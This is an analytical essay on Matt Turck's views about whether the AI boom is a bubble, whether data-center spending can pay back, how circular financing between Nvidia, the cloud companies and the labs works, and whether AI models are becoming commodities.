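# Matt Turck on the AI bubble, infrastructure spending and the economics of AI models

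## Who Matt Turck is and where he has set out his views

Matt Turck is a venture capitalist in New York and a partner at FirstMark, a firm that invests in young technology companies. His best-known work is the MAD Landscape, a map of companies in machine learning, AI and data that he publishes almost every year with a long essay on the state of the industry. In his recent essays, he often asks whether the AI boom is a bubble, meaning a period in which prices and investment run well ahead of what later earnings can justify, and whether the spending on chips and data centers can pay off. He also asks whether rival AI models are becoming interchangeable, and whether companies that build products on those models can make a profit.

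Turck co-founded TripleHop Technologies, an AI search company for businesses, and became an executive at Oracle after Oracle bought it, according to FirstMark's profile of him, *Matt Turck*. He then helped start Bloomberg Ventures, the venture arm of the financial-data company Bloomberg, before moving to FirstMark. He studied at Sciences Po in Paris and at Yale Law School. He organizes Data Driven NYC, a large meetup for people in data and AI, and hosts the MAD Podcast.

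The Capital Allocators podcast episode *New York Venture Investing at FirstMark Capital* describes FirstMark as a "seed and series A" firm, one that invests in startups' first funding rounds, with $3.5 billion under management. Its past investments include Pinterest, Shopify and Airbnb. Turck focuses on enterprise software, the programs that companies buy, and leans toward data infrastructure and AI.

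### The MAD Landscape

The map is a single crowded page of company logos in labeled boxes. In the classic layout, tools for storing and moving data are on the left, analytics and AI are in the middle, and finished applications are on the right. In *Full Steam Ahead*, Turck (2024) compares this layout to an assembly line that carries data from collection to a useful product. An interactive version adds a card of facts about each company.

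The 2012 original was called the Big Data Landscape and had 139 logos, according to dbt Labs' *The 2024 Machine Learning, AI & Data Landscape*. Ten more editions had appeared by 2025, with none in 2013, 2015 or 2022. The number of logos reached 1,416 in 2023 and 2,011 in 2024. Turck attributed the crowding to two waves of startup funding, the first for data infrastructure over a decade and the second for generative AI, and said few of the older companies had disappeared by the time the newer ones arrived.

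In October 2025 the logo count dropped to about 1,150. Turck and Kabeer (2025), in *Bubble & Build*, describe the cut as an editorial decision to keep the map legible, and they gave the freed space to large companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Editorial choices had also raised the 2024 total. Turck included many very young startups, and he complained that filtering was hard because every application company now called itself an AI company. Companies can also put themselves forward, as Turck (2025) asked readers in *Announcing the 2025 MAD Landscape (Coming Soon!)* to email corrections and suggest names. The logo count is therefore a poor measure of the industry's growth or decline.

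The boxes are more informative because they show what Turck thought had become a business in its own right. In 2024 he added boxes for monitoring AI applications and for AI safety and security. A year later he and Kabeer added one for agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks). They also removed the separate open-source box because open models and software had spread to every part of the map.

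### Essays, filing notes, podcasts and posts

Turck has made most of his arguments about the economics of AI in two essays. *Full Steam Ahead* came out on 1 April 2024, the date on his *Announcing The 2024 MAD Landscape*. It has 24 numbered themes and a survey of funding rounds, acquisitions and stock-market listings. *Bubble & Build*, published on 28 October 2025, has 25 shorter ideas. Turck wrote it with Aman Kabeer, a colleague at FirstMark, so its opinions are Kabeer's as well as his.

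The essays are Turck's most considered statements, but he does not stand behind every line equally. He introduces the 2024 themes as a mixture of worked-out thoughts and "largely just questions or thought experiments". He opens the theme on open-source AI by admitting that he wants to be provocative. He sets out both sides in the theme on Nvidia, then gives a verdict under the words "Our take". It is fair to hold him to a verdict like that, but a question in a heading, such as whether AI will kill the software business, is weak evidence of what he believes.

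His numbers also vary in quality. OpenAI, Anthropic and Databricks were private companies in 2024 and did not have to publish accounts, so he took their revenue figures from press reports and from what the companies chose to disclose.

He had firmer figures for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file an S-1, a document with its accounts and a list of its risks. In *Quick S-1 Teardown*, the investors Turck and Kabeer (2025) pick out CoreWeave's $7.9 billion of debt, its dependence on Microsoft as a customer and its reliance on Nvidia as a partner. They add that the notes are incomplete and are not investment advice. Turck's newsletter carried the notes on 2 October 2025, but they describe the share sale as still to come. Fortune's *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025’s first big tech IPO* (2025) appeared on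 3 March, and by 28 March the magazine was covering the sale in *In CoreWeave’s lackluster IPO* (2025). Turck and Kabeer almost certainly wrote in the weeks between, so the notes give their judgment before the market had priced the company, not their view in October.

The podcast calls for a different kind of caution, because its guests' views are not necessarily Turck's. Most guests are founders, executives and researchers, and many have something to sell. In a February 2026 episode of *The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck*, for example, Carina Hong, the founder of the startup Axiom Math, argues that AI needs formal verification, the checking of an answer by mathematical proof. Hong's company works in that field. Turck's invitation shows that he found the subject interesting, not that he agrees with Hong, and the same applies to any guest who calls AI a bubble or denies that it is one.

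Turck often jokes on X, where he posts as @mattturck, so a post about overpriced startups may be a joke rather than a forecast. He also jokes in his analysis. The first takeaway in the CoreWeave notes is labeled "Frivolity" and covers the company's start in cryptocurrency and its New Jersey address.

There seems to be no 2026 edition of the MAD Landscape. After *Bubble & Build*, the archive of Turck's newsletter up to 5 February 2026 contains only announcements of new investments. His latest full survey of the market therefore dates from October 2025, and it can be tested against the 2026 figures, which he could not have predicted in detail.

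### What FirstMark stands to gain

Turck makes his living by investing in companies like those on his map. Project A's *Matt Turck*, a conference speaker profile, lists Dataiku, Ada Support, Cockroach Labs and Synthesia among his investments. The newsletter adds Gradium (voice AI), Harmattan (defense) and Daytona (computers for AI agents to work on), all from the months after the 2025 essay.

*Full Steam Ahead* has an asterisk after the names of five companies: SurrealDB, Trace, Dataiku, Synthesia and Bittensor. Investors who write often mark their own holdings this way, and Dataiku and Synthesia appear in Turck's portfolio. The other three are probably holdings as well. The asterisks are weak disclosure because the essay has no key to them, and a reader who didn't know the custom would learn nothing from them.

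Turck's stake in the starred companies matters because he uses them as good examples. He argues in the essay that businesses will combine several AI models, large and small, from different suppliers, and he cites Dataiku, which sells a product for doing this. As an example of AI that large companies already use with quick results, he cites Synthesia, which makes AI video. Both claims should have support from someone without a stake, though his stake doesn't make them wrong.

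FirstMark's size may pull in the same direction. OpenAI raised $10.3 billion in the two rounds that Turck lists in 2024, about three times everything FirstMark manages. A firm of that size can take at most a very small stake in a leading lab that trains large general-purpose models, but it can afford a meaningful share of a young application company. Turck therefore has a reason to conclude that application companies can become lasting businesses. He also has a reason to welcome cheap, interchangeable models, since most of his companies buy access to models or help others use them. Like any early investor, he depends on later buyers who will pay more, so he has an interest in the view that the boom rests on real demand.

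Some of his other claims go against that interest. In 2024 he wrote that many startups in data infrastructure, a field he invests in, would run out of cash and fail. He also pointed to the rate at which users abandon consumer AI apps. In 2025 he and Kabeer called valuations "often stratospheric", which does not help an investor who wants to sell shares. These statements carry more weight than his optimistic ones, but perhaps not much more, because a venture firm also buys shares and benefits from lower prices when it does.

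The map also puts FirstMark in touch with founders, since those who want a place on it write to a FirstMark address. FirstMark invests in the field, so a survey that dismissed all of it as a mania would be poor advertising for the firm.

### Four terms from finance

Suppose a cloud company spends $600 million on servers. This is capital expenditure, or capex, meaning money spent on assets that will last for years. The company pays at once, but its accountants spread the cost over the servers' useful life through a yearly charge called depreciation. If the company expects the servers to last six years, the charge is $100 million a year.

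Say it rents the servers out for $300 million a year and pays $80 million for power and staff. Depreciation of $100 million brings its direct costs to $180 million. That leaves $120 million, or 40 percent of revenue, which is its gross margin. If better chips make the servers obsolete after three years, depreciation doubles to $200 million, only $20 million is left, and the margin falls to about 7 percent, even though the customers, the rent and the cash spent on the servers haven't changed.

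| Assumed life of the servers | Yearly depreciation | Left after direct costs | Gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 years | $100 million | $120 million | 40% |
| 3 years | $200 million | $20 million | 7% |

Much of a cloud company's reported profit depends on a guess about how fast its equipment will age. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* notes that assuming long lifetimes overstates current earnings if the servers lose their value sooner, and that analysts disagree about the size of the effect. Companies also differ in whether they count depreciation as a direct cost, so their published gross margins are not always comparable.

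Investors often state the price of a young, unprofitable company as a multiple of its revenue. Turck's 2024 figures for OpenAI were a valuation of $86 billion and revenue running at $2 billion a year, a multiple of 43. He gives 14.8 for Snowflake, a publicly traded data company. The two multiples aren't directly comparable, because Snowflake's uses the revenue investors expected over the following twelve months and OpenAI's uses current revenue. If OpenAI's revenue had tripled within a year, its $86 billion price would have been about 14 times the new figure, close to Snowflake's multiple. A high multiple is a bet on growth, and whether the bet was foolish depends on how much revenue then grows and how much of the new revenue is left after costs.

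### Who pays whom

The AI industry has four layers, and money passes between them in a chain. (Turck's map follows the path of data, so it divides companies up differently. In FirstMark's *The 2025 MAD (Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence & Data) Landscape* (2025), chips and chip-renting clouds share one corner of the AI section.)

- **Chipmakers**, above all Nvidia, sell processors to cloud companies, often inside servers that another manufacturer has built.
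- **Cloud companies** put the processors in data centers and rent them out. CoreWeave's customers take whole clusters for four years on average and pay 15 to 25 percent of the contract in advance, according to the technical notes of Glenn Lockwood.
- **Model labs** such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent this computing power to train and run their models, then charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, or by subscription. Turck cites press reports that Anthropic was paying more than half of its revenue to cloud providers.
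- **Applications** buy tokens from the labs and sell a finished product, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service agent, to businesses and consumers.

Some companies operate in several layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. The labs sell chatbots that compete with their customers' applications.

Suppliers also invest in their customers. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI by the time of Turck's 2024 essay, and OpenAI was a large user of Microsoft's cloud. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure Spending Frenzy?* recounts how Nvidia became a major investor in the labs and data-center builders that use its chips. When a supplier funds a customer, part of the supplier's revenue is its own money coming back. Only payments from businesses and consumers at the end of the chain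 bring in money from outside the industry and its investors.

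## Whether the AI boom is a bubble and whether the infrastructure can pay off

People who call AI a bubble may mean that investors overpay for AI companies, that the industry is building more data centers than it can fill, or that the technology is useless. Each claim can be true without the others, so someone can think AI is useful and still expect many of its backers to lose money. In the late 1990s the internet was plainly useful, yet investors overpaid for internet shares and telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers needed.

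Turck rejects the claim that AI is useless and accepts that many startups are very expensive. He has mostly asked questions about overbuilding. A firm answer would be hard to give, because whether spending was excessive depends on earnings that haven't arrived yet. At the Milken Institute's May 2026 panel *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, the journalist James Mackintosh recalled that Charles Kindleberger, who wrote the classic history of financial crises, defined bubbles as ones that popped. Mackintosh called the definition a bit self-fulfilling. An investor who has to decide beforehand can't use it, but can check the assumptions behind the spending while the boom is still going on.

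### From 2024 to "this isn't 1999"

In April 2024 Turck counted three AI hype cycles in about a decade. The first followed a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, the second came with the chatbots of 2017 and 2018, and the third began with generative AI in November 2022. He wrote that the third was intense enough to feel like a bubble, because the technology was impressive, ordinary people could see that it was, and venture investors had a lot of unspent money and little else in technology to spend it on. The last reason is the worrying one, since investors with nowhere else to put their money push up prices regardless of the merits of what they buy.

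He also had doubts about demand. Much of what large companies spent on AI in 2023 went to trials, often from innovation budgets, and he wondered how many executives had bought it only to avoid looking slow. He expected large companies to need three to five years to put generative AI to work.

In *Superintelligence, Bubbles And Big Bets*, a podcast episode of 8 November 2024, Turck and Kabeer (2024) debated whether the AI boom was a bubble, against the background of $200 billion of infrastructure investment by Meta, Google and Amazon. They spent eight minutes on the bubble and then ten on AI progress and demand.

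The fullest version of the argument came a year later, when Turck and Kabeer (2025), in *Bubble & Build*, wrote that the market was frothy again "but this isn't 1999". Their case has five premises:

1. In a big technological shift, companies spend before they earn.
2. The spending pays off only if demand arrives "in a big way".
3. Habits change slowly and adoption is uneven, so demand may be late.
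4. The shift is real all the same, and AI companies already have revenue that is often growing fast.
5. Bubbles can be silly and still pay for useful things, as they did with railroads.

In this argument, existing revenue separates 2025 from 1999. It does distinguish today's leading AI companies from the many dot-com startups that had almost no sales, but the telecom companies of 1999 had millions of paying customers and still overbuilt. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* calls the same boom a bubble because OpenAI had made $1.4 trillion worth of deals on $13 billion of reported revenue. Turck and Kabeer could accept both numbers, since a company can have real revenue and still promise to spend about a hundred times that amount.

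The second premise is the weak point because Turck and Kabeer don't say how much demand would be enough, or by when. Almost any outcome short of a collapse would fit what they wrote.

### Startup prices

The evidence that prices are too high is strongest for young companies. In 2024 Turck complained of "eye-watering valuations for very young companies" and compared the deals to those made when interest rates were close to zero. In 2025 he and Kabeer described an "AI premium", the extra amount investors pay because a company works in AI. They found it especially in agents, the most advanced models and anything growing fast, even where it was doubtful that customers would stay.

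Cathy Gao of the venture firm Sapphire also told Fortune (2025) that some valuations had "far outstripped" any fundamental measure, but she warned against dismissing them, because the companies were growing faster than any before them and nobody knew how large they could become. This is the best defense of the premium, but it can't explain a price that rises faster than the business grows. In October 2026, Beliūnas reported in *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* (2026) that the startups in seven recent deals by the venture firm Sequoia had risen in value about 31-fold, on average, within a month. One extreme case could have raised that average, and the figure comes second-hand from a briefing to an endowment. Still, hardly any company becomes 31 times better in a month, so most of such a rise must come from investors competing to get in.

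### When the spending pays back

Overpriced startups mainly hurt those who bought the shares. Far more money is in data centers, and whether it pays off depends on timing. In a hypothetical example (the figures are not Turck's), a company buys $100 billion of chips. The chips bring in $10 billion in the first year, and their annual revenue grows by $10 billion every year after that. Power, staff and other running costs take 40 percent of the revenue, and the rest goes toward recovering the price of the chips.

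| Year | Revenue | Left after running costs | Total recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $12 billion | $18 billion |
| 3 | $30 billion | $18 billion | $36 billion |
| 4 | $40 billion | $24 billion | $60 billion |
| 5 | $50 billion | $30 billion | $90 billion |
| 6 | $60 billion | $36 billion | $126 billion |

The company loses $10 billion if the chips last five years and gains $26 billion if they last six. If revenue starts a year behind schedule, even chips that last six years bring back only $90 billion, the same $10 billion loss. Without that delay, the six-year case returns about 5.6 percent a year, so a company that had borrowed the $100 billion at 8 percent would still lose money.

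Turck framed the question similarly in *Dylan Patel*, a February 2026 episode of The MAD Podcast. He asked Patel, whose firm SemiAnalysis studies the chip supply chain, whether there was a capex bubble or whether the industry was investing too little. Later he suggested that the bubble was partly a question of whether the data centers and the demand would "land" at the same time. He also said that large companies take time to adopt AI however good the models are, which repeats the earlier premise about slow habits.

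The estimates in the episode are Patel's. He expected the industry's AI revenue to be running at more than $100 billion a year by the end of 2026. If half of that went to computing and the equipment lasted five years, the industry would need about $250 billion worth of equipment. The largest cloud companies were about to spend some $500 billion in that year alone, so in theory, he said, they were spending twice what they should. He didn't call it a bubble yet because he counted the excess as research. Earlier spending that earned nothing had produced the models that customers were now paying for. He volunteered that he was biased, since companies pay him to analyze this supply chain.

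Patel's comparison understates the excess because it counts only one year's spending against all the equipment the industry needs. Chips from earlier years were still running, so the industry had more than double the equipment it needed. But cloud companies also build for next year's customers, which makes the excess look larger than it is. By Patel's figures, AI revenue was roughly tripling in a year, and if it tripled again, the industry would need $750 billion of equipment.

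He then offered his own payback example, in which a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $50 billion and lasts five years. It earns nothing for the first two years and then $20 billion a year, or $60 billion in all. Patel granted that this was a poor return. It comes to less than 5 percent a year, and even less if the $20 billion must also cover power and staff.

Spending plans kept growing after the episode. In June 2026 the investment manager William Blair (2026) put the year's planned capex at Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at nearly $650 billion. If 60 percent of revenue is left after running costs, as in the table, recovering that sum in five years takes about $217 billion of revenue a year, and the next year's spending comes on top. The yearly revenue needed from AI is somewhat lower, because part of the money goes to ordinary cloud computing and to buildings that outlast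 chips. Dubach could trace only $63.2 billion of AI revenue from businesses in 2025 to an auditor's standard, a minimum that excludes revenue from consumers.

Demand has since grown quickly. *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, by the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), notes that Google's cloud revenue was 82 percent higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before, while Microsoft's grew 40 percent and Amazon's 28 percent. *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes an estimate that computing power costs $10 to $15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. If that revenue is typical, the table's 60 percent is too pessimistic. But the $50 million is a peak figure for one successful lab, and it covers computing used to serve customers, not to train the next model.

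This is good evidence that demand is arriving, but it doesn't yet show that there is enough to pay for the infrastructure. Business customers alone probably can't provide enough. Creative Strategies' *The Inference Payback* lists other conditions that must be met at the same time, including paying consumers, data centers that stay busy and a falling cost per token.

### Railroads and chips

The railroad comparison supports a different argument, that a bubble can leave a country better off even though the people who paid for the railroad may have lost everything. The New Atlantis' *Are We Under-Bubbled?* reviews *Boom*, a book by the investors Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber that makes this argument at length. They hold that a few huge successes more than make up for the losses when bubbles collapse. Their claim is about society as a whole, and those gains don't necessarily repay a lender whose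 borrower has failed.

The comparison is shaky even for society. Railroad investors of the later 1800s built thousands of miles of track for traffic that never came, according to an article on Slashdot. Much of the fiber laid in the late 1990s was eventually used, but only decades later. Fiber can stay in the ground until someone needs it, but a chip bought in 2026 can't sit idle that long, because newer chips will do the same work more cheaply within a few years, and the chip itself may wear out.

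The boom is therefore likely to leave behind the slower-aging equipment around the chips. Patel treats data centers and power supply as longer-lived than the chips themselves. When Turck raised the "peace dividends" of the boom, Patel mentioned power grid upgrades that cloud companies are paying for and other people will use. The chips will also leave behind the models they trained, although models date quickly too.

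### Nvidia

In 2024 Turck asked whether Nvidia was overvalued at $2.2 trillion. Its share price had risen fivefold since late 2022 and its sales threefold. He concluded that Nvidia might come under pressure in the short to medium term as the shortage of AI chips eased, but that the long-term outlook for AI chip makers in general, including Nvidia's rivals, was "incredibly bright".

The optimistic half has held up well. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice that of a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The warning hasn't really been tested, because it depended on the shortage easing and William Blair was still describing supply constraints in June 2026.

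Nvidia's results are weaker evidence about whether there is a bubble than their size suggests. About 93 percent of its revenue came from data centers, and that revenue is other companies' capital spending. It shows that those companies are still buying, but the dispute is over whether they will earn the money back. A chipmaker's sales would look strong until its customers stopped buying.

### Money that comes back around

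Nvidia also pays for some of its own sales. Turck flagged a version of this in 2024, in "compute for equity" deals with "potential round-tripping" that outsiders didn't fully understand. In these deals, a lab gives a cloud company shares in exchange for computing time, and the cloud company can count the sale as revenue.

By 2026 the sums were much larger, and Turck told Patel that the debt and the circular deals made the whole structure fragile in a way that could be "a little unnerving". Patel called the deals "completely fine". In his example, a lab agrees to rent a data center for five years for $65 billion but has only enough cash for the first year. Oracle spends $50 billion to build it, trusting that the lab will grow or that another tenant will take over if it doesn't. Nvidia buys shares in the lab for each gigawatt the lab orders, which helps to pay the early rent. In Patel's view,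 everyone gets something of value, and a guarantee from a rich company merely lets a capable builder borrow.

That defense works if one lab fails while the others keep growing. It is much weaker if demand falls short of expectations everywhere, because the replacement tenants would also be in trouble and the shares Nvidia had accepted would lose value.

The usual historical warning is Lucent, which made telephone equipment and lent customers the money to buy it in the late 1990s. Tunguz put Nvidia's investments at $110 billion in 2025 and its exposure, relative to revenue, at 2.8 times Lucent's. But Nvidia is far richer than Lucent was, and could now lose the entire sum and earn it back in two quarters. The sharpest sceptics concentrate on Nvidia's customers and their lenders, who have no such cushion. Carrigan, in *What kind of AI bubble are we in?*, isn't convinced that the data centers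 are irrational, but compares the circular financing and opaque accounts to the financial engineering that ran from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, to the crisis of 2008.

CoreWeave has all of these traits. In their notes on its filing, Turck and Kabeer called it a mix of cloud provider, hardware company and startup, riding a market wave that was "sudden and unproven". The $7.9 billion of debt that worried them was about four times its yearly revenue of $1.9 billion, and more than half of that revenue came from one customer, Fortune reported when CoreWeave filed. The loans work somewhat like mortgages, with the equipment as collateral, so a fall in the value of used chips would hurt the lenders too. Lockwood also points out that many parties play two roles. Nvidia supplies CoreWeave's chips and rents clusters from it, and CoreWeave's lead investor, Magnetar, pays it for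 computing power for other companies Magnetar owns shares in.

CoreWeave's shares had a poor first day on 28 March 2025, according to Garfinkle (2025), in *CoreWeave's IPO disappoints in opening hours*. Some observers took this as a sign of a coming AI bust, but Kahn (2025), in *In CoreWeave's lackluster IPO, some see signs of a looming AI bust*, argued that CoreWeave's problems were mostly its own. CoreWeave still attracted investment. On the day Turck and Patel recorded their conversation, Nvidia announced that it was putting $2 billion into the company, and Patel said Nvidia would also help secure land and power and back some of the commitments. Nvidia's support helped CoreWeave keep growing but also made it more dependent on Nvidia, the partner that Turck and Kabeer had singled out as a risk.

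### The market falls of 2026

Investors grew less patient in the fall of 2026. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). The wider Nasdaq fell much less and was about 12 percent below its October record on 5 November, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value after March 2000.

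A fall like this means that buyers will now pay less for the same expected profits, or that they expect smaller profits. This is consistent with the claim that prices were too high, but it doesn't show that data centers are standing empty. Some of its causes also had little to do with AI's merits. Investors were worried about financing and returns, but also about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

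On 30 November the early-stage investor David Cahn expressed a view close to Turck's, but much more bluntly. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026) wrote that capex had reached unsustainable levels, that circular deals made this worse, and that the falls were "probably just the beginning". Cahn also judged the technology stronger than ever, citing recent progress in chip design, electrical engineering and battery research. A year earlier, in *AI in 2026*, Cahn (2025) had predicted both data center delays and faster adoption by users, so this mixed view predates the crash.

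Cahn and Turck agree that the technology is real and that some prices were absurd, but they differ on the infrastructure spending. Turck left open whether demand would catch up, while Cahn thinks the spending became disconnected from how people use AI and turned into a trade on shortages and rising prices. Cahn also has an interest here, since an investor in young companies gains if money moves from data centers to applications. Sequoia, which published the earlier essay, backs one of the companies on Cahn's list of successes. Still, the complaint about investors who would fund infrastructure but not applications is sound, because someone has to use the computing power.

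### If AI stopped improving

Turck asked in 2024 what would happen if generative AI reached a plateau. He answered that it might not matter much to founders and their investors in the medium term, because even if progress ended the next day, bringing the existing models to one industry after another would still provide years of business.

Patel told Turck in 2026 that if model progress stopped, all the spending would be for nothing. The two statements can both be true because they are about different companies. A cloud company that builds for ever larger models needs progress to continue. A startup of the kind Turck invests in, such as one that sells software for insurance claims, could work for years with the models it has, and a glut of chips would make its computing cheaper.

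Cahn's essay contains the best objection to Turck's claim, though it is about a market crash rather than a plateau. When funding became scarce in 2022, software companies could survive by cutting staff, because they kept around 80 percent of their revenue after direct costs. Most AI startups have few staff to cut and spend nearly all their money on computing, so they need new investment to keep going, and many venture funds had already spent their whole budgets in 2026. A plateau would probably frighten the same investors. The opportunity Turck described might well outlast a plateau, but many of today's startups could run out of money before they could take advantage of it.

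## Whether AI models are becoming commodities

Model labs will keep little of what businesses spend on AI if customers can get the same thing elsewhere for less. In 2024 Turck said everyone's favorite question of the past 18 months was whether the industry was watching "a phenomenal incineration of capital into ultimately commoditized products" or whether the labs were the next Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's very profitable cloud business. *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, published by Tech Policy Press, explains that a commodity is something like corn or crude oil, where one unit is as good as another and sells for the same price.

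Turck saw several signs that AI models were becoming commodities. No lab could hold a lead. When he wrote, one version each of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini performed better than OpenAI's GPT-4, but the order changed every few weeks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were catching up. Turck could also name six startups besides OpenAI and Anthropic that were training large models, a skill once thought so rare that one or two companies would win everything. Customers could switch suppliers easily, and he saw the start of a "race to the bottom" on price.

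The last point is the most serious. Frequent changes in which lab leads show that the labs are closely matched, but customers may still care which model they use. If they can also switch in an afternoon, they can change models over even a small difference in price.

### The model and the company

Turck wrote that AI models might become commodities, but that the labs would still have "an immense business opportunity" because they had begun to sell applications and tools on top of their models. He thought cloud providers had done the same, using applications and tools to attract and keep customers while making their money on computing and storage that differ little from one provider to the next.

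His evidence was very fast revenue growth. Anthropic, for example, was forecasting $850 million for 2024. This growth showed that customers were buying, but not that they would stay or that they paid enough to cover the cost of serving them.

Turck didn't expect every lab to escape commoditization. A lab with an average model and few users has nothing to set it apart from its competitors. Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, had raised $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation, and Microsoft then hired its team in what he called a "non-acquisition acquisition". He wondered whether this was an admission that the world didn't need another chatbot, or even another model provider. He put Inflection in a "second tier" with Stability AI, and thought that only OpenAI, Anthropic and perhaps Mistral, a French lab, had pulled ahead.

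He also had doubts about the leaders. He thought OpenAI was trying to do everything at once, from consumer search to developer tools, and that its app marketplace had been disappointing. Those doubts weaken his answer if the labs' profits are to come from what they build on top of the models.

### How far the cloud comparison holds

To leave a cloud provider, a company has to move its databases, rewrite the software it built around that provider's tools and retrain staff. Switching AI labs is much easier. According to Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, nearly every supplier accepts requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so a switch takes two lines of code.

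That probably understates the trouble of switching models. Turck noted in 2024 that different models give different results, so a customer who switches has to check and adjust for the differences. Customers who have adapted a model with their own data usually can't take it to another supplier. Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, describes models as "fairly sticky" because many users install an open model once and never replace it. Labs therefore have some hold on their customers, but less than cloud providers do.

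The comparison is weaker on profit, because clouds make theirs on computing power they own, while labs rent most of their computing power, often from those same clouds. Turck cited press reports that Anthropic was spending more than half its revenue on cloud providers to run its models. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing, still nearly half of its $11.6 billion in revenue, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. That share had fallen sharply since the end of 2025, when Anthropic spent far more on computing than it earned.

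The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's products and compete with it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic has begun to buy chips for some data centers itself, which will make it more like a cloud company but also give it a cloud company's capital costs.

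Models are expensive to train and can lose most of their value when a better one appears, while a data center keeps earning after a competitor opens a newer one. In *Another one*, the blogger benn imagined a lab that had built ten models. Eight were worthless, the ninth had a free equivalent, and only the tenth kept the company in business. In benn's view, clouds would lose their customers slowly, while every model company was "eighteen months from dead".

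A made-up example shows how the length of a lab's lead affects how quickly it recovers the cost of training a model. The lab spends $1 billion on training. After running costs, the model earns $300 million a month while it is the best available and $30 million a month once a rival catches up. A six-month lead brings in $1.8 billion. With a two-month lead, the lab earns $600 million and needs more than another year to recover the remaining $400 million.

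Contrary to the forecast, the leading labs did not die within eighteen months. Falling prices alone needn't ruin a supplier. AWS has cut its prices 134 times since 2006, by Dubach's count, but still reached an operating margin of 39.5 percent in early 2025 because its costs fell and its customers stayed. Dubach doubts that labs can repeat this with models alone. Turck could agree, since he expected applications and tools to keep customers from leaving.

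### How open models push prices down

Only a closed model's owner, or a partner the owner has chosen, can sell access to it, so the price can help cover the cost of training. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and the hosts have no training costs to recover because they didn't pay to train it. If one host charges $2 for a million tokens that cost $1 to produce, another can charge $1.50, and hosts will keep undercutting each other until the price is near $1.

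Turck named Together AI, Anyscale and Replit as hosts of this kind and said they were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. His example was that several suppliers had cut their prices at the same time for embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a computer can search it by meaning.

Prices have since fallen sharply. By Dubach's figures, matching the original GPT-4 on hard science questions cost $30 per million input tokens in early 2023 and less than 10 cents with an open model three years later. That is a 300-fold drop, or a little under sevenfold a year. Dubach also cites the research group Epoch AI, which estimates a median fall of 50-fold a year, but its estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the task, so no single rate is very meaningful. Closed labs have cut prices too. According to a comment quoted by Ball in *Joy and Curiosity 93*, OpenAI was charging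 about one-thirteenth of the original price for the abilities of its March flagship four months later.

Open models cost money to train, and whoever pays for them needs a reason to give them away. In 2024 Turck thought Meta might be undercutting everyone with its free Llama models. Meta later planned to switch to closed models, though it has also promised some open versions, according to Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open*. Nvidia gives models away because it would rather sell chips to many customers than to a few giants that might design their own. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, thinks Nvidia will still have this incentive after the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, but calls his departure a major setback for open models in the United States.

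Turck also wondered whether there were too many open models. Hundreds of thousands were available, many of them toys or weekend projects, and some rose quickly in the popularity rankings without becoming useful. He expected cloud providers and other large companies to put most of their support behind a handful. The crowding has continued, and Interconnects reports that the chance of anyone trying a typical new model falls every month. The 2025 map no longer has an open-source box, which is consistent with his earlier worry because a few models can spread everywhere while most go unused.

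### Open and closed models in 2026

Turck wrote little about China in his 2024 essay beyond the sentence "Then there is everything happening in China", and a commenter noted the gap. The best open-weight models now come from China, so testing his view requires other people's figures.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek caused the first shock in January 2025, with an open model that came close to OpenAI's best. In Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (2025), the analyst Patrick Moorhead said that the American labs had "momentary advantages but haven't built durable moats". Dubach cites a Stanford survey in which the gap between open and closed models shrank from 8 percent to 1.7 percent in a year on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on competing answers.

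The gap between open and closed models then widened again. Tunguz describes the two as roughly level for nearly a year, until GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 pulled ahead in 2026. In July the Chinese lab Moonshot responded with Kimi K3, and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8. Public scores may overstate how well open models perform, because labs compete hardest on the popular tests. Turck was right that open models were catching up, but the closed labs have kept improving theirs, and in late 2026 the best open models were still some months behind.

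AI model prices vary too much to look like those of a commodity. In early 2026 Alibaba charged 10 cents per million input tokens for Qwen 3.5 Flash, while Anthropic charged $3, or 30 times as much, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Alibaba's own tests, a model from the same Qwen family matched or beat Sonnet on some benchmarks. Either customers found Claude better than the benchmarks suggested, or they hadn't got around to switching. Better quality would protect the labs for as long as they stay ahead, but slowness to switch would do so only until customers noticed the price difference.

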